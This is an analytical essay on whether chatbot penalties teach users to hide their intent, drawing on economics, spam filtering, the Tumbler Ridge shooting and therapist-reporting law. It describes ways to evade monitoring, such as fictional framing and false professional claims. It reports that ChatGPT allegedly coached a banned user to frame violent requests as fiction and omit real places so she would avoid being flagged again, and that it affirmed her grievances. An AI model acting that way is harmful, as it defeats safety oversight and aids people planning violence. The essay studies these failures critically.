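# Do penalties for risky requests teach people to hide their intent from AI?

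## How a penalty can change what people tell an AI system

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), limit what the chatbots will help with, typically excluding weapons, fraud and planned violence. When a user asks for help with one of these, the company can have the model decline. It can also warn the user, suspend or close the account, or refer the matter to the police. A punitive response is one that leaves the user worse off than a refusal alone would.

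Companies penalise people to stop misuse, but some users may keep the same purpose and change only the wording. If penalties lead people to hide or misdescribe their purpose instead of stating it and their circumstances openly, the company loses information that would help it tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. There is little direct evidence about users of AI services, but the reasoning predates chatbots and comes mostly from the economics of law enforcement and the long fight against spam.

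### From a refusal to a call to the police

OpenAI trains its models towards what it calls safe completion, in which the model declines the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with caution. When automated tools find a problem in a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI usually issues a warning or blocks the reply, and bans people only for egregious behaviour, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. As an intermediate step, Anthropic may apply stricter filters to people who break the rules repeatedly, and it lifts them after a period with few or no violations, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*.

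Temporary suspension and permanent closure are more severe than these steps. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a closure can also involve banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This threshold drew public attention after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, whose perpetrator had earlier had a ChatGPT account closed. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company chooses among these steps based on how severe the violation is and whether the user has done it before. Starting with mild penalties and moving to more severe ones in this way is called a graduated response.

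Software scans conversations first, because nobody reads them all. It includes classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories such as harmful and harmless), other AI models, lists of blocked terms and tools that match uploads against known illegal files. Trained staff then review what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They either dismiss the case, act on the account or send it up for a deeper investigation. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. What users say about their purpose therefore matters both when software screens a conversation and when staff review it.

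Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). These totals include accounts banned for breaking other terms or for using the service from an unsupported country, so they are not a count of risky requests. In the latest period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of those appealed. The reversals give little indication of how many of the millions of unappealed bans were mistaken.

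### Four people with the same question

Suppose four people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine would kill an adult.

One person has just watched a crime drama, cares little about the answer, and will move on if refused. Another is a nurse on a night shift, or a novelist writing about a poisoning. This person needs the answer and has a truthful explanation, but a liar would give the same one. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *My ChatGPT account Access has been terminated. I need some help*, a South Korean novelist and cartoonist describes losing an account over research and fiction writing. The story is unverified but plausible.

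OpenAI has good reason to want candour from a user in despair, because ChatGPT can point to a local crisis line only if something in the conversation suggests that the user needs one. Its stated threshold for calling the police concerns harm to others, but a frightened user may not know that, and people respond to the penalty they imagine. In another forum thread, *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, a user who wanted to discuss personal trauma complains that the rules are unclear but the emails clearly threaten a ban. Another participant mentions an unknown algorithm that counts warnings. This anecdote is also unverified, but it shows the kind of belief that could make someone say less.

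The last person plans to poison somebody. The answer is worth a lot, and no truthful explanation would help to get it.

All four can send the same sentence, which makes them hard to tell apart. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty for violence in general, which people bring up out of fear, anger or interest in the news, and in fiction and history. A penalty triggered by the sentence applies to all of them, and each will react according to how much they value the answer and how much the penalty affects them.

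### The incentive as a calculation

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the pattern. An answer is worth V to the user, and a penalized user loses F in the same units. Disguising the request means a loss of 10, which covers the effort of inventing a story and the vaguer answer that a question without its context tends to get. The company detects a candid request with probability 0.6 and a disguised one with probability 0.2. A user whose request is detected gets no answer and receives the penalty. Not asking is worth zero.

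Candour then yields 0.4V − 0.6F, and disguise yields 0.8V − 0.2F − 10.

For a user with V = 20, candour yields 8 − 0.6F and disguise yields 6 − 0.2F. Candour is better while F is below 5, and disguise is better from 5 to 30. Above 30 both yields are negative, so the user gives up. For a user with V = 200, disguise is already better at F = 0 (150 against 80), and giving up is better only when F passes 750. The table adds a casual user with V = 10 and lists the yield of candour first, then that of disguise.

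| Value of the answer | F = 0 | F = 10 | F = 50 | F = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10 | candid (4; −2) | gives up (−2; −4) | gives up (−26; −12) | gives up (−476; −162) |
| V = 20 | candid (8; 6) | disguises (2; 4) | gives up (−22; −4) | gives up (−472; −154) |
| V = 200 | disguises (80; 150) | disguises (74; 148) | disguises (50; 140) | gives up (−400; −10) |

Disguise yields more than candour whenever 0.4(V + F) is greater than 10, which means whenever the value of the answer (V) plus the size of the penalty (F) is greater than 25. A user who is refused loses the value of the answer, so even without a penalty, disguise is the better choice for anyone who values the answer at more than 25. Adding a penalty leads some people who would otherwise have been candid to disguise their intent.

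With these numbers, a penalty as low as F = 10 ends candour entirely, because everyone who still finds it worthwhile to ask does better by disguising their intent. As F rises further, the users who value the answer least drop out first. A user gives up when F exceeds 4V − 50, or sooner if the answer was never worth a disguise. At F = 50, everyone with V below 25 has stopped asking, which includes the crime-drama viewer but not the poisoner.

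If 100 half-hearted wrongdoers with V = 20 face only refusals, they ask candidly, and 40 of them get what they want. A moderate penalty of F = 10 leads them to disguise their requests, which doubles the number of harmful answers to 80. A heavy penalty of F = 50 stops all of them from asking, so there are no harmful answers. This difference partly explains why sensible people can hold opposite views of penalties.

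In the model, candour raises everyone's risk of detection, but this may not be true for the nurse. If a truthful explanation lowers her chance of a refusal and penalty to 0.1, compared with 0.2 for a disguised request, she has no reason to disguise anything, however large F is. The number of legitimate users who stay candid therefore depends heavily on whether the company believes them.

### What the economics of avoidance adds

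Economists studying fines reached a similar conclusion. Gary Becker concluded that the most efficient way to deter offences is to combine a large fine with a small chance of getting caught, since detection costs money and raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can act to lower their chance of getting caught. Under that assumption, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because it also leads offenders to put more effort into avoiding detection.

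Sanchirico (2006) turned this into a general principle in *Detection Avoidance*. A sanction discourages the violation, but it also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on hiding it: "The greater the penalty, that is, the more imperative the cover-up." In Sanchirico's example, a longer sentence for securities fraud deters some fraud and makes the remaining fraud harder to find. We can't tell from the principle which effect is larger.

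AI companies also penalize the hiding itself. OpenAI, for example, lists attempts to bypass safety filters among its grounds for a warning. Sanchirico argues that punishing concealment leads offenders to conceal less, but also to hide their remaining concealment more carefully. A clumsy jailbreak (an input meant to make a model give what it is trained to refuse) becomes less attractive, while a plausible story about a night shift, which is hard to identify as evasion, becomes relatively more attractive. Sanchirico prefers to change how investigators gather evidence, using the limits of memory and the fragility of joint lies. Something similar may work for chatbots, since a false identity is harder to keep consistent over a long exchange than in one message.

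A related idea is called marginal deterrence. If a small offence carries the same penalty as a large one, the penalty gives a person who has already decided on the small offence no reason to avoid the large one. A service that closed accounts over a first reckless question would have no further threat, apart from the police, against a user who goes on to ask for a detailed plan. This is a reason to make penalties heavier for more serious requests, and it holds even if every penalty deters.

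### What happens to detection

In the calculation, recall (the share of harmful cases that a detection system catches) falls from 60% to 20% when harmful users start disguising their intent. The number of flags also falls, so a company that tracked only flags would see an apparent improvement.

The damage can carry over into later conversations. OpenAI has described cases in which a request looks benign unless it is read alongside subtle signs of harmful intent in a separate conversation, and it has built short safety summaries to pass that context along. These summaries can only include what the user revealed, so if someone has learned to hide their anger in the first conversation, their request in the second will look ordinary.

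A penalty can also lead users to take risky requests to another account, another company's chatbot, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a developer watching. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when the law sets the same penalty for several ways of dodging tax, many taxpayers choose the ways that are hardest for the government to detect. A ban from one closely monitored service could likewise push the most determined users to wherever monitoring is weakest.

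A penalty can also reveal what triggered it. If a warning arrives minutes after a particular message, the user can tell which message caused it. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* argues that legal sanctions in general can give people both the incentive and the guidance to reshape their conduct to escape them. Companies still have good reason to explain their penalties, because an appeal is close to useless without reasons. OpenAI may send users the details and reasons for a decision. A ban without explanation would protect the detection method somewhat better, but it would leave a banned novelist with no idea what went wrong.

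Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Strategic Classification* that keeping a classifier secret would not protect it for long, because outsiders can often work out how it behaves from its results. They model a two-move game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects, and a second player, Contestant, sees it and may alter the input at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected gains 2 by being accepted and alters the input whenever that costs less than 2. Their opening example is a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books, and the number of books no longer predicts how well a pupil will do.

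A user's claim to work in a particular profession becomes weaker evidence when refusals teach other users to make the same claim falsely. Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that they work in some profession, and 50 of them intend harm. A reviewer who reads every such conversation finds one harmful user in 20. Then 4,000 harmless users, tired of refusals, learn to make the same claim. The 50 harmful users are now 1% of 5,000, so the reviewer has to read 100 conversations to find one. Genuine professionals also lose, because the company has much less reason to believe them. If the other 950 users in the original group were telling the truth, the share of true claims falls from 95% to 19%.

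The earlier paper *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game against an adversary who alters malicious messages, and assumes that innocent messages stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for email, where few people would think of rewording a birthday greeting to get it past a filter. It fits chatbots badly because people with innocent questions meet refusals too, and it leaves out people like the crowd of 4,000, none of whom meant any harm. Hardt and colleagues' game fits chatbots better because both good and bad students may buy books.

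They propose judging people by features that are hard to fake. For a broad family of cost functions, they give an efficient method whose accuracy is close to the best possible against users who game the rule, but the problem is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. A chatbot company can apply the idea by asking users to prove their profession instead of just stating it. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help index lists a Cyber Verification Program alongside its pages on identity checks.

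### Spam filters and simulated fraudsters

The longest record of people adapting to automated filters comes from email. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* covers the early part of that record. Early spam had predictable subject lines, such as MAKE MONEY FAST!, so simple header filters could discard it. When filters began to scan the body for words like "viagra", spammers put stray punctuation inside the words or broke them up with meaningless formatting code that readers couldn't see. Filter designers removed these insertions and then counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words to mislead filters that rely on word frequencies.

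Dalvi and colleagues describe the same pattern with naive Bayes, a popular type of filter that worked well at first but became less effective as spammers learned to fool it. Twenty years later, Google (2023) described spammers still trying to fool Gmail, using lookalike letters, invisible characters and stuffed-in keywords. Google responded with a new way of turning text into numbers that handles such tricks better. This raised spam detection by 38%, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail spam detection has received its 'largest defense upgrades in recent years'*.

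Spam filters mostly just block messages, which corresponds to F = 0 in the calculation. Spammers disguised their mail anyway because a delivered message was worth more to them than the effort. This is good evidence that blocking alone leads people with a strong motive to disguise what they send. But we can't infer much from it about the effect of adding a ban or a police report, and spammers are hardly typical of people who talk to a chatbot.

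*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulates something closer to repeated bans, on a social network whose users are AI agents. In one experiment, 100 agents behaved like ordinary people and 10 tried to defraud them, while another AI model monitored public activity and flagged suspects. The experimenters ran five rounds of bans, removing 20% of the malicious agents in each. After every ban, the remaining fraudsters received the removed agent's public record and adjusted their behaviour. The monitor's average recall, the share of fraudsters it flagged, fell from roughly 90% to about 75%. It removed no ordinary agents.

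In this small example of the mechanism, a ban shows the other fraudsters what gave an offender away. But the experiment simulates agents rather than people, and the experimenters built the learning in by giving the agents the record each time. Their instructions also told the fraudsters to deceive as many users as possible, so bans could not deter any of them from continuing. The size of the drop also warrants some caution, because the monitor's recall was 74.5% in a separate test without rounds of adaptation, about the same as at the end of the adaptive experiment.

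### The case for penalties

A defender of penalties can accept most of this and still have a good case. The most dangerous users disguise their requests whatever the company does. In the calculation, the person with V = 200 hides the purpose even at F = 0, so the penalty isn't the cause. But a penalty can change the behaviour of everyone less determined, and if it is heavy enough, many of them stop. There is little doubt that punishment deters to some degree. Sanchirico cites a review in which Steven Levitt and Thomas Miles conclude that deterrence explains a substantial part of the patterns of crime, though far from all.

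Bans also work on people who don't fear punishment, because they take away the means to offend, an effect called incapacitation. In Ren and colleagues' main test of banning, the share of ordinary agents who lost money fell from 15% to 3%, with no false accusations. A monitor that missed a quarter of the fraudsters still prevented most of the fraud. For human users, the effect depends on how hard it is to come back after a ban. A ban tied to a passport is harder to get around than one tied to an email address, and Anthropic has begun to ask some users to verify their identity, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

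Disguise also limits what people can get. As Dalvi and colleagues observe, a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product, and someone planning an attack who can only ask about a character in a novel gets help suited to a novel. In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach argues that the burden offenders bear in avoiding punishment can stand in for more expensive punishments such as prison, so the law should sometimes encourage such avoidance. Disguise can also leave traces, as the stray punctuation did in spam. If better monitoring raised the chance of detecting a disguised request in the calculation from 0.2 to 0.5, disguise would beat candour only when V + F exceeded 100. The user with V = 20 would never disguise a request, and the user with V = 200 would give up asking at a penalty of 180 instead of 750.

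That last result is probably the best argument on this side, although it supports better detection more than harsher penalties. The research on crime tends to support this too. Sanchirico also cites Paul Robinson and John Darley, who found no general deterrent effect from how legislators write criminal rules or set sentences, but allowed that changes in policing might have one. The defense of penalties is also weaker for the person in despair, whose silence is a bad outcome even though it appears in the data as one fewer risky conversation.

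Flagged requests could fall after a crackdown either because penalties deter people from making harmful requests or because they teach people to disguise them. To tell which, a company would need to examine the conversations that nobody flagged. It could take users with similar first violations and randomly give some a plain refusal and others a warning or short suspension. Reviewers who did not know which users had been penalised would then read a sample of everyone's later conversations, flagged and unflagged. If penalties deter, harmful requests should become rarer in both sets. If penalties lead to disguise, harmful requests should become rarer in flagged conversations but hold steady or increase in unflagged ones, and penalised users should start to cite a profession or a novel more often as the reason for a request.

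The company would also have to follow people to their new accounts, since otherwise a user who has switched accounts looks the same as one who has stopped. It should check whether people warned during a conversation about self-harm ever raise the subject again. Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals, but these could be the same whichever view is right.

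## A banned ChatGPT account and reports to the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. It did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. The shooting has since led to dozens of lawsuits and two magazine investigations, so there is an unusually detailed public record of what she did before and after the ban.

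### From the first flag to the second account

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations several times in June 2025, according to Owen and Hayes's policy brief to two Canadian ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy.

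Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, reports that a group of OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police, until company leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and took no further action. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them.

OpenAI could ban a user for breaking its rules on violence, but it would tell the police only if the danger seemed both credible and imminent. Van Rootselaar met the standard for a ban but, in the view of OpenAI's leaders, not the standard for a police report. OpenAI says most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user, so a ban usually alerts only the user that the company has noticed.

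OpenAI has a system meant to recognise people who return after a ban, including those banned over violence, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. O’Leary writes that the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

By then Van Rootselaar had killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and five students and a staff member at the local secondary school. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that about two dozen other people were injured. The day after the attack, OpenAI met provincial officials to discuss a possible Canadian office, in a meeting arranged weeks before. The province told Global News that the company mentioned no evidence about the shooting to anyone in government, though it asked for a police contact the following day.

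### OpenAI's letter and the looser threshold

O'Leary's letter is dated 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers raised the case with OpenAI in a meeting. In it, O'Leary defends the June 2025 decision on the evidence OpenAI had at the time, since the reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. O'Leary also concedes that OpenAI would now refer the June account to the police under looser criteria. The company had loosened them with advice from mental health, behavioural and police experts, because a user may be planning violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing with a chatbot.

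O'Leary dates the work with those experts to "several months ago", so it began before the shooting. There may have been a period when OpenAI would have reported the June case to the police under its new rules, but the case was already closed. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of old bans under the new rules. Such a review seems like little work compared with scanning everyone's conversations, and it wouldn't have depended on OpenAI finding the second account.

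In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local helplines and better detection of people who return after a ban. It said it would periodically reassess the threshold at which its automated systems flag conversations about violence. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In its public statement of 28 April, OpenAI kept the phrase "imminent and credible" and repeated that a user need not specify the target, means and timing.

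### How the requests changed after the ban

To learn from a case like this whether bans teach people to hide their intent, we need to know whether the hiding began before or after the ban. If Van Rootselaar had been presenting her requests as fiction all along, the ban could not have taught her to do it.

The order of events became public in September 2026, when Mother Jones published an investigation by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that after the ban, Van Rootselaar used her new account to tell ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed the old one. ChatGPT told her why she had been flagged. It then reportedly advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical to avoid being flagged again. ChatGPT still refused some requests, but she got around the refusals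 by repeating the requests or altering them slightly in the way it had suggested.

So the fictional framing that Follman describes came after the ban, and the chatbot proposed it.

OpenAI closed her first account after she asked about mass-killing scenarios at a real, well-known place, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). But on her second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to leave out real places, which would remove the detail a reviewer needs to identify a target.

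Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and spoken to several people with knowledge of it. He does not disclose his sources, and OpenAI declined to answer his questions. His reporting is detailed and nobody has publicly contradicted it, but it is one journalist's selection from a record that outsiders cannot inspect. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a second Mother Jones investigation, published in November, which alleges that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar with weapons and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. That timing fits the second ChatGPT account better than the first, though it isn't conclusive, and it doesn't change the order of the ban and the disguise.

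If ChatGPT's advice supplies the cover story, the effort of disguising a request, set at 10 in the earlier calculation, might drop to 2. Disguise would then serve the user better than candour whenever V + F exceeded 5, instead of 25. The casual user with V = 10 would do better by disguising a request even with no penalty. OpenAI could reverse much of this by training ChatGPT not to coach people on OpenAI's enforcement, which would help whether or not bans are a good idea.

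It is harder to say how much the ban contributed to the disguise. The advice was reportedly meant to avoid another flag, which suggests that the penalty played a part, not just the refusals. But Van Rootselaar also used the technique to get around refusals, which she would have met even without a ban. Someone this determined might well have found it on her own within a few attempts.

Her disguise was also far from complete. She told the service that it had banned her. According to Follman, the two accounts contained long violent fantasies, talk of becoming notorious, and graphic images of violence and self-harm, and on the day of the attack she asked about past school shootings. Any of this might have alarmed a human reader, but it isn't clear that one ever saw the second account. OpenAI has said it did not know about that account until after the shooting, and Follman says the company has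 not told him whether its systems ever flagged it.

There are at least three possibilities. The software may have flagged nothing, perhaps because the fictional framing worked or because the threshold for a flag was too high. A reviewer may have dismissed a flag without knowing that the user had a previous ban for violence. Or a flag may have been waiting in a queue for review. Only the first would be good evidence that disguise got past the monitoring, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what happened.

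### The lawsuits

The families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman on 29 April. They claim that the company should have warned the police and that GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was a defective product, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). One complaint alleges that the model would "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts instead of challenging them or directing the user to real-world help. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to act when the shooter returned on a second account. OpenAI says that it had a system for catching repeat violators and that she got past it.

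On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints. Bond reports that these add the allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which reviews such cases, found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the police. The complaints say the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled that recommendation.

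OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Lehane had no part in the referral decision, that the investigators and lawyers report to Kwon, and that public relations played no role. In the complaint that names Lehane, the plaintiffs make their claim "on information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it.

The plaintiffs say the investigators found a credible threat, while OpenAI says it did not find credible and imminent planning. Both could be true if the investigators believed the threat but saw no date or plan. The courts would then have to decide whether a company may wait for signs that an attack is near before telling the police, which is a harder question than whether public relations staff interfered.

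British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province wants damages, partly for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). It too alleges that leaders overruled the safety team, but this claim relies on whistleblowers who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, so it adds little independent support to the Journal's reporting.

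Much of this would be easier to judge from the conversations themselves, but the province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The police, however, say every company they have asked for information in the investigation has complied.

### Whether another response would have worked

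One reading of the case is that the ban made OpenAI lose track of a dangerous person. In June 2025 the company had a named account, a history of violent conversations and staff who were worried about it. After the ban she had a new account with no history, and advice on how to keep it in good standing. If OpenAI had left the first account open under stricter filters, as Anthropic does with some repeat violators, the next alarming message would have appeared in the same account as all the earlier ones.

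This argument has some merit, but it depends on OpenAI acting on what it sees. The company had already seen enough to worry its own staff, and it still didn't call anyone. Watching the same account for more months would have helped only if a later message had persuaded the company to report her, and meanwhile the chatbot would have kept talking to her about violence. The ban also didn't put her out of OpenAI's reach, because she stayed with the company and her new conversations passed through the same monitoring. If she had run a model on her own computer, OpenAI would have had nothing to find. Instead, it failed to connect two accounts on its own service, which is a more ordinary problem and probably easier to fix.

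The plaintiffs suing OpenAI argue instead that it escalated too little. The company has partly conceded this by saying that it would refer the same account to the police today. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that make such reports mandatory, and told NPR that the case shows the moral hazard of leaving safety decisions to the company. It is unclear what a report would have achieved. Police visiting in June 2025 might have found grounds to act, or the teenager might have told them it was all fiction. The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine failures in state systems, how the shooter got the weapons, the supply of mental health care in remote areas, and the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The effect of a report in June would have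 depended on several of these factors.

A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, as some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and 10 of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers report 100 accounts to the police, including 4 of the 10 attackers. Under a looser rule, they report 1,000, including 8 of the attackers. The looser rule doubles the number of attackers reported, but it also adds 896 reports about people who would never have hurt anyone.

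That comparison assumes that people keep talking as before. If the reports become widely known and half of the attackers learn to hide their plans completely, the looser rule catches 4 of the 10, the same as the strict one, and the extra 896 people are reported to the police for nothing. If fewer than half hide their plans, the looser rule still catches more attackers. So the case for reporting more depends on how many dangerous people would hide their plans in response, which nobody has measured.

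The first detection was possible because Van Rootselaar wrote openly enough in June 2025 for software to pick her out from among hundreds of millions of users. People who plan attacks often signal their intent to someone beforehand, which specialists in threat assessment call leakage. Prevention relies heavily on those signals reaching someone who acts on them. Such signals can now appear in conversations with a chatbot. If the usual result is a ban that leaves the person free to return, knowing more about what gets detected, later signals will be weaker and nobody will have acted on the earlier ones.

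The same fact can support calling the police earlier. If the first candid conversation may be the only one, the company should act on it. Of watching, banning and reporting, a ban alone is then the worst choice, because it warns the user without bringing in anyone who could check on her. That seems to be the most defensible lesson from Tumbler Ridge, although it leaves open whether more reporting would frighten others into silence.

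Even this limited evidence comes from a case that became public because it ended in a massacre. If OpenAI banned another user in the same week and that person dropped a violent plan, no reporter would have heard about it. There may be many such people or none. We also can't know whether, without the June 2025 ban, Van Rootselaar would have started disguising her requests anyway, attacked sooner, or not attacked at all. Discussing the lawsuits, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. He worries that very strict rules would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

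### What each company reports, and an arrest in Florida

OpenAI's public position on reporting users to the police has become firmer since summer 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the Tumbler Ridge ban, described a small team that reviews conversations from users who are planning to harm others. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company "may" refer the case to the police. By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped the word "may", which leaves less room for discretion.

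By contrast, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring cases of suicide or self-harm to the police, out of respect for privacy. It has since taken steps to involve other people. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but the parents can't read the conversations. In April OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Its April statement still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

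This division makes sense for encouraging candour, since a person in despair has more reason to speak openly if the police won't be sent. But it is hard to apply to someone like Van Rootselaar, whose accounts reportedly contained both self-harm and violence against others, and who died by suicide after the attack. A user with both kinds of thoughts can't know in advance which policy will apply, and may feel safest mentioning neither.

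Anthropic has reported users too. In Bonita Springs, Florida, a woman allegedly told Claude that she planned to attack a nearby sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026), citing local television in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that software flagged the conversation and an employee read it, as had happened at OpenAI, but that Anthropic then judged the threat credible and informed the local police. Prosecutors charged the woman with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida.

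This appears to be the response that the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have made. Nobody can tell whether it prevented an attack, because a successful intervention and a false alarm look alike afterwards. The sheriff said the woman admitted to using Claude like a "diary", and Wilkins infers that she did not know employees could read it. If so, she was candid because she thought nobody would read what she wrote, and no penalty could have deterred her because she didn't expect one.

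The next person has less reason to make that mistake. Wilkins's article has the subheading "Watch what you tell Claude," which is roughly the lesson a reader would draw. Some of those readers may be planning violence, but many more will be angry or frightened people who use a chatbot as a diary and would never hurt anyone. If they stop confiding in it, the company gets fewer false alarms but loses the chance to calm them down or point them to help. Laws that require therapists to warn of dangerous patients raise the same worry.

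The charge also shows how little control a company has over the size of the penalty. Anthropic could decide whether to make the report, but not whether it led to a conversation on the doorstep, a psychiatric assessment or a felony case. OpenAI consults mental health experts, which may help it choose which cases to refer, but the user's fear will depend mostly on what the police do next. A company that wants people to stay candid therefore has a reason to care where its reports go. A crisis team that includes a nurse would be less frightening than a sheriff's deputy.

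### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government responded by introducing Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content, and have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A new digital safety regulator would oversee these requirements and take about 18 months to set up once the bill passed.

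A crisis protocol could range from showing a helpline number to sending the police, so its effect on users' candour depends on details the regulations would have to specify. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, suggests requiring chatbots to recognise signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, direct the user to help and then end the conversation.

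Ending the conversation is more doubtful, although it does stop the chatbot from making things worse, which is a real danger. Kristie Carrier, a mother from New Brunswick, is suing OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice in July 2025. Alice had first raised thoughts of suicide with ChatGPT more than a year earlier. Carrier alleges that the chatbot at first directed Alice to seek help but later reinforced harmful views and pushed her into isolation. She wants the court to impose "hard stops" on conversations about self-harm. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, Alice was candid for a year and it did her little good, so candour is clearly worth protecting only where the company can do something useful with it.

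But a person who loses the conversation each time they mention suicide may soon learn to keep talking to the chatbot without mentioning it. A protocol could avoid some of this by ending only the dangerous line of discussion and keeping the chatbot available to help the user reach a person. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, thinks Ottawa also needs to deal with chatbots' tendency to affirm whatever a user tells them. If Follman's report is accurate, the chatbot did this on Van Rootselaar's second account, when she complained about a ban for violent content and it took her side.

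## Patients' candour when doctors and therapists may report them

Therapists had to decide when to report a dangerous person decades before chatbot companies did, so there is more evidence about how people respond to the risk of being reported. Doctors and therapists normally keep what patients tell them confidential, because a patient who fears exposure may leave out what the doctor needs to know. But confidentiality has exceptions. Depending on where they work, doctors may have to report child abuse, certain infections or drug use in pregnancy. In the United States, the exception for patients who threaten other people grew out of a killing in California in 1969.

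### The Tarasoff rulings

Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his therapist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore wanted Poddar held in a mental hospital for observation and wrote to the campus police for help. The officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, ordered staff to destroy the notes, and ruled out any further attempt to confine Poddar. Poddar stopped therapy and persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her shortly after she returned.

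This account comes from her parents' lawsuit, and the Supreme Court of California based its decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) on it. If it is accurate, Moore alerted the police, as the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have done, but the police let Poddar go.

The court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn people whom their patients endanger. *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock, Vari and colleagues, 2006) explains that after a rehearing in 1976, the court replaced this with a duty to protect those people, and warning them became only one way to do so. The duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning that person or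 calling the police.

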